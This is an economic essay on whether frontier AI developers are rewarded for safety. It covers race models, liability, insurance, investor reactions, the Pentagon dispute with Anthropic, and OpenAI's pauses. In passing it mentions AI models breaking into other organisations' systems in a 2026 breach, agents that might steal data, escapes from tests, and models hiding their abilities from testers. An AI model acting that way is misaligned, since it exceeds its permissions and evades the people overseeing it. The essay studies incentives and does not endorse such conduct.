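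There is much less public evidence about pay and promotion. In 2024, after a US government review criticised its security culture, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to cybersecurity goals and made security part of every employee's performance review, which shows that a large company can reward caution. Outsiders don't know whether any frontier developer does anything as systematic for dangerous AI capabilities. A developer could settle much of this by publishing its bonus criteria or by reporting what happened to the careers of people who delayed a launch.

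### The staff letter on pacing AI development

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research so much that people could no longer understand or control the results. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

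The letter is strong evidence that concern about AI isn't confined to safety teams. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Wang, who was still at OpenAI, later guessed that 8 to 10 per cent of employees at frontier developers had signed.

The employees' letter calling for a US-backed global effort to manage AI risks is weaker evidence that companies would make sacrifices for safety, because signing it required nobody to delay a model. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Anthropic welcomed the letter, and OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI at some point. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google offered only a general statement about developing AI safely. A scheme that slowed everyone could also suit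 the companies already in the lead.

A pseudonymous GitHub user's copy of the list, made on July 28, has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's lead fits its reputation for safety, but its chief executive and several other founders had signed, so some employees may have found it easier to sign than to refuse.

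Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, but others apparently worried about putting their names to a request that senior executives at their own companies had publicly supported. Employees that cautious are unlikely to tell a manager that an imminent launch should be stopped.

### What conduct can't reveal about motive

A company that values safety and a company that values its reputation will often do the same thing. Suppose that the first would delay a launch after a bad test 80 per cent of the time, and the second 60 per cent of the time because it fears exposure. These figures are invented, but they show how little a public delay can prove. An observer who thought the two kinds of company equally likely, and then saw a delay, should put the chance that this company values safety at:

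0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

Now suppose that nobody outside could ever learn about the bad test, so the second company would delay only 10 per cent of the time. A delay would then raise the chance to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. But outsiders almost never see this kind of delay, which would reveal the most about a company's motives, because they don't know there was anything to delay for.

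Motives are also hard to infer from bad conduct. OpenAI's staff may have continued the test before the Hugging Face breach because they didn't care about safety, because they were under pressure, or because they misunderstood what they saw, which can happen even to people who value safety deeply.

People within a company also have different motives. The executives who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the managers who reportedly rushed the tests and the researchers who objected all worked for OpenAI. Each group's influence can change when someone leaves or the company needs money, so a correct judgement of the company's motives today may not predict how it will handle the next dangerous model.

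Internal messages written before a decision come closest to showing why people made it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of these public, just as Elon Musk's lawsuit led to Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models. But employees who expect a court to read their messages will write more carefully or discuss the difficult parts in person.

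## Why might a profit-seeking company spend too little on safety?

Outsiders can't easily observe a developer's motives, so economists often start by assuming that a company cares only about profit. Such a company would still spend something on safety, because accidents drive away customers and lead to damages and fines. But it would reject any measure that costs more than it saves the company, however much harm the measure would prevent to other people.

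Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI while all three worked at OpenAI. They treated pure profit-seeking as a worst case rather than an accurate description of AI companies, because people's other motives rarely make them less cautious.

### How safety normally pays

Suppose a car maker sells cars with faulty brakes. Buyers who find out will choose another make or pay less, injured drivers and pedestrians can sue, and a regulator can order a recall. Customers, liability and regulation all turn harm to other people into a cost for the company. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason drug companies don't race each other to the bottom on safety, although they profit from reaching the market early.

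Customers can reward a developer only for safety they can observe. A hospital can't inspect a frontier model for hidden dangers, just as a passenger can't check an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which models cause accidents doesn't help if the first accident is a catastrophe. The developer may not know how dangerous its model is either, and a developer that underestimates the danger will spend too little even by its own standards.

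Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The hypothetical biology model could meet every buyer's needs and still help someone start a pandemic that harms people who never used it. Economists call this harm to third parties an externality.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause others, but victims have to show whose product hurt them. If AI-generated fakes gradually made people distrust everything they read online, nobody could work out how much of the damage one developer had done.

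Liability also gives a company less reason to spend on safety when the potential damage exceeds what it can pay. Once a disaster bankrupts a developer, its shareholders lose nothing more if the victims' losses double. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage.

Regulators can require safeguards before anyone gets hurt, which avoids both problems with liability. But regulators need to understand the technology in detail and may act too slowly, and developers can threaten to move abroad.

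Finally, safety work takes time. A company that launches first may win customers who find it hard to switch later and secure scarce chips and researchers. Each month of extra testing puts some of these advantages at risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It costs the developer $1 billion a year to run and another $3 billion in delayed sales. The developer can lose at most $200 billion, and the victims would bear the rest. The expected yearly benefits are:

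Society: (0.02 − 0.01) × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

The company: (0.02 − 0.01) × $200 billion = $2 billion

Suppose a safety measure that delays sales would cost a company $4 billion and gain it $2 billion, while the benefit to society would be $10 billion. The company would refuse, and society would lose that benefit. The measure would probably cost society less than $4 billion, because some of the delayed sales would go to rivals and those customers would still get a product.

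Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each mechanism matters.

| Change to the example | Company's gain | Company's cost | Does it adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Victims can trace the harm to the company only half the time | $1 billion | $4 billion | No |
| The company could lose $500 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| Buyers can see the measure and pay $2.5 billion more for it | $4.5 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
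| Rivals must adopt it too, so delay costs only $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

The most a company can lose varies widely between developers. Anthropic's reported value at its listing exceeds the whole loss in the example. If its shareholders expected to pay for that loss in full, they would want the measure, though they would still be indifferent between a $2 trillion disaster and a $20 trillion one. A start-up worth $5 billion would value the measure at only $50 million a year.

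### The race model

The cost of delay depends on what rivals do, and their decisions depend in turn on what they expect the company to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, built a simple model of this. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
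- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

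Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, which is worth more when enmity is high. The extra danger hurts it only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The two effects balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

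With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team's expected payoff, using the formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), is

*s* × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*] = 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08

If all five took full precautions, each would get 0.2 and be better off, but any one of them could then gain by cutting its own safety a little.

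More knowledge can also increase the danger. With the same *μ* and *e*, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead. Teams that don't know how capable they or their rivals are can't react in either way.

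Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because in that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model's pessimistic result comes mostly from its assumptions that the winner takes everything, that caution always slows a team down, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes recklessness. Each team also chooses its safety level once, without a chance to respond to the others. If teams didn't care who won, so that *e* was 0, they would all choose complete safety.

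### What changes when companies can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. Each firm's profit grows with its own progress at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. Safety research advances at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety research.

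In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leading model is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level with safety won't stay level with it permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, firms can sustain restraint but not all-out racing. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Purely selfish firms may therefore slow down together if they think the danger is great enough, but will race if they think it is small. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore tend to disagree about whether voluntary restraint can work.

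Knowledge of rivals has a different effect here. If firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Frontier developers watch and respond to each other's releases, so this result seems a better guide than the older one to whether they should be open about their internal models. The older result still matters for a race too short for anyone to respond.

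Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons why developers race. Each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and each wants to win the commercial prize. In the main scenario, three racing developers have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 33 per cent if each developer had to count all the danger its research adds, which is roughly what perfect liability would achieve. It would fall to 12 per cent if speed no longer helped anyone win the prize, and to 6 per cent under a common limit on research chosen to maximise the developers' joint profits.

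These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced an assumed racing speed. When he started from 25 per cent instead, the contest explained, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and the common limit. The more robust conclusion is that liability wouldn't remove the whole incentive to race.

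A company may even race to build artificial general intelligence when building it has a negative expected value for the company. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which this happens once the market is large enough.

### The case that safety pays

Some critics doubt that being first is worth so much. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new techniques, and that AI products have few of the network effects that protect an early leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may even wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' mistakes. If late entrants do nearly as well as early ones, the $3 billion cost of delay in the worked example could fall almost to zero, and the company would adopt the measure.

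Some safety research also improves the product. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research but made chatbots more useful. A profit-seeking company will pay for this kind of work without any pressure. It has much less commercial reason to study whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, since customers may never notice if it is.

Competition can strengthen a company's incentive to invest in safety when failures harm the buyers themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In his model, competing agencies generally invest more in preventing such errors than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the underlying model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic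 risks such as pandemics, so his result supports optimism only about lesser harms such as bad advice and offensive answers.

Concern for its reputation also gives a company reason to prevent some harms to people other than its customers. A developer that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will want to avoid a scandal. But a damaged reputation can't hurt a company much more than bankruptcy would, and the damage comes too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

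The most ambitious argument is that a safety-minded leading company can raise its rivals' standards, an effect Anthropic's leaders have called a "race to the top". If a careful company builds a model as good as anyone's, customers, employees and governments may ask why other companies don't take the same precautions. If rivals responded by adopting them, the company's safety spending would reduce the risk from their models as well as its own.

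Its effect depends on what rivals gain by not copying. Suppose two developers each earn $8 billion if both are careful and $3 billion if both are reckless. If only one is careful, it earns $1 billion and its reckless rival earns $10 billion. Let *p* be the chance that the other company is careful. A developer then expects to earn:

Careful: 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 7*p*

Reckless: 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p*

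Being reckless earns a company $2 billion more whatever the probability *p* that its rival is careful, so setting a good example doesn't change the rival's decision. Now suppose buyers can tell the two products apart, and a reckless company earns only $6 billion against a careful one. Recklessness then earns an expected 3 + 3*p* billion dollars, and caution earns more if *p* is above one half. A leader that proves it is careful can then change its rival's decision.

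The record since 2023 fits this fairly well. OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety policy, which it may already have been working on, and in promising to admit embedded evaluators. These steps were visible and cost little in sales. Rivals didn't promise to stop as firmly as Anthropic had, and Anthropic eventually weakened its own promise. Companies seem to copy a leader's inexpensive safety practices much more readily than its expensive ones.

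### What a board can correct

A board can fix the mistakes that make a company spend less on safety than its own interests require, but it has much less power over harm to other people.

| Reason for spending too little | What the board can do | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Management underestimates the danger | Get advice from people with no stake in the launch | Incident reports from other developers |
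| Buyers can't see how safe a model is | Publish independent audits | Common standards, so that buyers can compare |
| Delay costs sales | Test earlier and avoid promising launch dates | A rule or agreement that binds rivals too |
| Strangers bear the harm | Accept lower profits, if those who control the company allow it | Liability or compulsory safeguards |
| Losses exceed what the company can pay | Accept lower profits here too | Compulsory insurance, or rules that apply before any harm |

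In the worked example, the board might reduce the cost of delay from $3 billion to $0.5 billion by having the model tested halfway through training. The measure would then be profitable, so directors could justify it on financial grounds alone. If the delay can't be avoided, directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully approve the measure at a loss, but they would have to do so year after year while rivals spent the money on better models.

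Compulsory insurance could make a company take account of losses it could never pay. To cover the full $1 trillion, an insurer would need at least $20 billion a year without the measure and $10 billion with it, so the developer would spend $4 billion on the measure to get the lower premium. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because the cover would protect victims from losses that its shareholders would never bear. Insurers would also need to know whether the measure worked, and Askell and colleagues warn that some AI disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover. A legal requirement to adopt the measure avoids that problem, but the regulator must know which measures are worth requiring.

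Agreements between companies most directly address what a company loses by delaying, if someone can enforce them. Askell and colleagues note that peer reviews among nuclear plants have a better reputation than Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation programme, perhaps because a regulator backs the reviews with real penalties.

Developers could also agree to share the winnings through a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This could reduce what the losers of a race stand to lose, which is the enmity (*e*) in the race model. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and *μ* still at 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the modelled chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent.

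An agreement that covers safety work but does not limit the speed of development may achieve less than its signatories expect. Gan applies his model to the White House accord, which sets no such limit. In his main scenario, if every developer raised the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because developers would use some of the added safety to race faster. If one developer alone slowed to the pace set by a common limit, it would achieve only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that would result if all three did so.

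## Do customers, investors and insurers reward safety in practice?

A developer that cares only about profit will still pay for safety if customers, investors or insurers make it profitable. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, where misleading investors could expose it to lawsuits, that its focus on safety may attract business customers but that its precautions may also slow it down relative to rivals.

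### What a delay costs Anthropic

Models less than six months old brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The newest models therefore earned about:

0.8 × $16.96 billion / 3 ≈ $4.5 billion a month

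A month's delay to all of them would cost that much only if every customer waiting for a new model stopped paying for the old one. Most would probably keep using the older version of Claude. If a tenth of the spending went to a rival, Anthropic would lose about $450 million for each month of delay, and more if those customers never came back. The 80 per cent figure shows how quickly customers upgrade when Anthropic releases a better model, which is weaker evidence of how quickly they would leave.

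There is some evidence that customers notice when Claude falls behind its rivals. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, whereas The Tech Portal's figures imply growth of about 140 per cent in the second. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and partly on data retention issues with its Fable model. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about quality, delaying a model for a long time on safety grounds could also slow revenue growth.

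A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for computing power. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, or about $5.8 billion a month. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing raised roughly $79 billion more. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model by several months. A pause of several years would be much harder to fund, because its commitments are nearly seven times the cash and short-term investments it held in September.

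### What business customers complain about

Business customers' best-documented complaint about AI in 2026 is the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 per cent of which reported savings from AI of less than 10 per cent. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

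Nobody appears to have published a survey or purchasing data that separates buyers' demand for safety from their demand for performance. A good study would offer buyers two models with the same abilities and price but different safety records, and measure how much more they would pay for the safer one. Anthropic's sales don't show whether customers reward safety, because a company may buy Claude for its safety record, its programming ability or both.

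Business customers may also define safety narrowly, for example as an agent not deleting their files or leaking their data. Anthropic could win many sales by offering that kind of safety and still earn nothing extra for a filter on the hypothetical biology model.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for limiting how people may use its models. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

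In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company lost its contract. On March 3 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The Pentagon could then stop its contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

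| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" that might compromise a military system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it |
| Does the supplier need hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
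| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The appeals court also found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the designation, but treated this as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

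The $200 million contract was worth only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single later quarter. The wider cost is harder to establish. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, notes that this is the company's own estimate. Anthropic is suing over its losses, so it has a reason to make them sound large.

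Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts or losing access to it. According to Mondaq, however, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

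Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, to about $11.5 billion, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more to other developers than the money Anthropic lost. The judges gave some weight to Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and to a statement by Anthropic that one possible operation would break its terms of use. They accepted that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths, even if the developer meant no harm. This is a reasonable worry for a military, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the armed forces may do. But the court's reasoning also means that a government customer can lawfully treat some safety training as a defect. A developer that wants military contracts now has a financial reason to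 promise fewer limits.

### Consumers who switched to Claude

Consumers reacted in the opposite way. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its contract. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US users uninstalled ChatGPT the next day, February 28, at almost four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country.

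Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60 per cent since the start of the year, and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Some of that growth must have come before the dispute reached its peak. Free users also bring in little money and take up computing power. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

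Safety may not have been the users' main reason for switching. Some were angry with OpenAI for taking a deal that Anthropic had rejected. Others may have disliked the Trump administration, or tried Claude because it was suddenly in the news. People can also have opinions about surveillance and autonomous weapons without the technical knowledge they would need to judge the quality of a biology filter.

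### What shareholder votes show

Shareholders can express their views on AI safety by voting on proposals at a company's annual meeting. Microsoft's votes are easier to interpret than Alphabet's or Meta's, because no founder controls the result. In December 2023, about 21 per cent of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. At Apple, which isn't a frontier developer, a 2024 proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37 per cent.

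Support at that level is substantial for a proposal that management opposes, but both proposals asked only for a report. A shareholder who voted for one might still object to a costly delay, and a shareholder who voted against it might care about safety but think the company already published enough. Large fund managers have also become less willing in recent years to support environmental and social proposals generally, so a low vote need not reflect a view about AI. None of these proposals had shareholders vote on whether to give up revenue by holding back a dangerous model, which would be much more informative.

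### Valuations after the breaches

OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so neither had a share price that could fall. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in the two companies, but their other businesses are so large that any effect on their share prices would be very hard to isolate.

OpenAI's fundraising suggests that it did not expect investors to punish it severely for its role in the Hugging Face breach. In late September, two months after that role became public, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The higher figure was an asking price, not a completed sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which could explain some of the increase.

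Anthropic offered its shares to the public after disclosing four hacking incidents and devoting almost a third of its prospectus to risks. David Hsu, a business professor, told CBS News that the company was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors still wanted the shares, and Anthropic raised the price to $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million.

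*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) described a strong first day in a weak market, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported that the shares closed below the offer price on their fourth day.

| Date | Anthropic's share price | The wider market |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | Offered at $83 | AI shares had been falling for weeks |
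| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | US indexes reached seven-month lows |
| November 23 | Closed at about $87.60 | The Nasdaq had its best day since April 2025 |
| November 24 | Closed at $81.91 | The Nasdaq fell 1.5 per cent |

Anthropic's shares fell on November 23 while most of the market rose, so a general fall in technology shares can't explain the drop. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, points to the company's governance and the large supply of shares. The supply explanation is more convincing, because investors had been able to read about the founders' control and Anthropic's public benefit status since October 26 and still bid the price above the planned range three weeks later.

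The share price may have fallen for other reasons. Some employees could sell shares from the first day of trading, and Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million worth the next day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also mentions rising interest rates and competition from cheaper open models. The market rose on November 23 because Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, a strong advocate of open models, as chief executive. The fall may therefore provide almost no evidence about whether investors reward safety.

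Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, considered Anthropic's duty to balance its mission with shareholders' returns. It gave the company 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after the prospectus came out. PitchBook evidently didn't think public benefit status was a serious defect, but it thought the prospectus could lower the score much more than raise it.

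On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as making clear that the company won't slow development on its own. Investors who believed the prospectus had little reason to expect an expensive pause, so the share price can't show how they would react to one.

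Share prices are also a poor guide to the worst risks. An investor who thinks AI might kill everyone gains nothing by selling their shares beforehand, because the money would be useless afterwards.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful developers less or refusing to cover careless ones. But they have no record of past losses from AI catastrophes on which to base prices for that coverage.

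Anthropic doubts it could buy enough insurance, however careful it is. It warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

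Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover even its $1.5 billion settlement with copyright holders, which is 0.15% of the $1 trillion disaster in the earlier worked example. OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy disputed the figure.

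The National Law Review says that insurers are writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary business policies while starting to sell separate AI cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Some specialists, such as Armilla, do offer cover. Armilla's policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, pays for certain losses when an AI product makes mistakes. These policies mainly help businesses that use AI, and they are far too small to cover the losses of a developer whose model might start a pandemic.

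A broad exclusion does little to reward safety because it treats careful and careless developers alike. Cyber insurance shows how this could change. Insurers excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies that had covered them implicitly, and a separate market developed. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that didn't use basic protections such as a second login step. Insurers could similarly require AI developers to isolate their tests properly, since escapes from tests are common enough to study. Setting a condition for a disaster that has never happened would be much harder.

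Insurers have a more direct interest in board oversight when they sell directors' insurance, which paid for the shareholder settlements at Boeing and Meta. Sellers reports that Anthropic warned of rising costs for this insurance. Worries about AI safety might be one reason, but any newly listed company worth over a trillion dollars is an attractive target for shareholder suits. No public evidence shows that any frontier developer pays a lower premium because it has a stronger safety committee.

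Sellers also reports that Anthropic has agreed to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If the other party is a customer, the promise gives Anthropic more reason to prevent harm, but it also gives the customer less reason to check safety.

### What developers spend on safety

A developer that gained a lot from safety would presumably spend a lot on it, but no frontier developer publishes a full safety budget. The available figures cover different things.

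| Developer | Figure | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023, promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, over four years | Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it |
| OpenAI | Staff working on long-term AI safety fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024 | An estimate by a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Anthropic | Expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its work with Accenture on evaluation | A forecast, and only one part of its safety work |

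Anthropic's forecast works out at $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue. This leaves out the company's own researchers and their computing power, so it understates total spending on safety. It also doesn't show that Anthropic spends more than OpenAI or Google.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. One developer might include every engineer who works on refusals, cybersecurity or offensive language, while another counts only research on keeping control of advanced models. A company could also assign the cost of training on human feedback to either its safety or its product budget. Staff numbers can mislead too, because a small team with a great deal of computing power may achieve more than a large team without it.

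The wording of OpenAI's 20 per cent promise matters because the promise covered only the computing power the company had already secured in 2023. If OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the company could keep its promise with only 2 per cent of the new total.

These figures exclude revenue that a company chooses to forgo. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the lost sales may have cost more than many safety projects, but an accountant wouldn't record them as spending. The size of a developer's safety budget therefore may not show how much revenue it gives up for safety or whether it ever delays a release.

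### OpenAI's revenue during the pauses

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is some evidence against the strongest version of an argument executives often make, that a developer can't slow down while its rivals continue. The Business Times reported on August 13 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. The company kept some training on hold for part of the following seven weeks. On September 29, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion.

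If both figures are right, revenue rose by roughly 75 per cent in under seven weeks. The figures may not be comparable, because companies calculate annualised and recurring revenue differently, and OpenAI didn't confirm the second figure to Reuters. But even if the true increase was much smaller, the pauses didn't cause customers to abandon the company.

The pauses weren't a very hard test, though. OpenAI stopped training future models but kept selling existing ones, and it launched GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses, so customers had a better product in September than in August. Any damage from paused training would appear months later, if OpenAI's next model was late or worse than its rivals'. The same is true of Anthropic, which paused its riskier training for several weeks in a quarter when its revenue grew by 47 per cent.

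The same figures are evidence against the idea that the market punishes safety failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and its revenue kept growing. Customers might have left if the agents had stolen their data, but the main victim was another company. Many businesses had also built OpenAI's models into their software and would have found it expensive to switch. Some customers may have left but been outnumbered by new ones. California's lawsuit may yet make the breach expensive for OpenAI, but that penalty would come from the state rather than from customers.

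The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a developer can afford caution, because OpenAI had planned to start selling it in October. If OpenAI's revenue holds up in the last quarter of 2026, its managers will find it harder to tell their board that the company can't survive a delayed launch.
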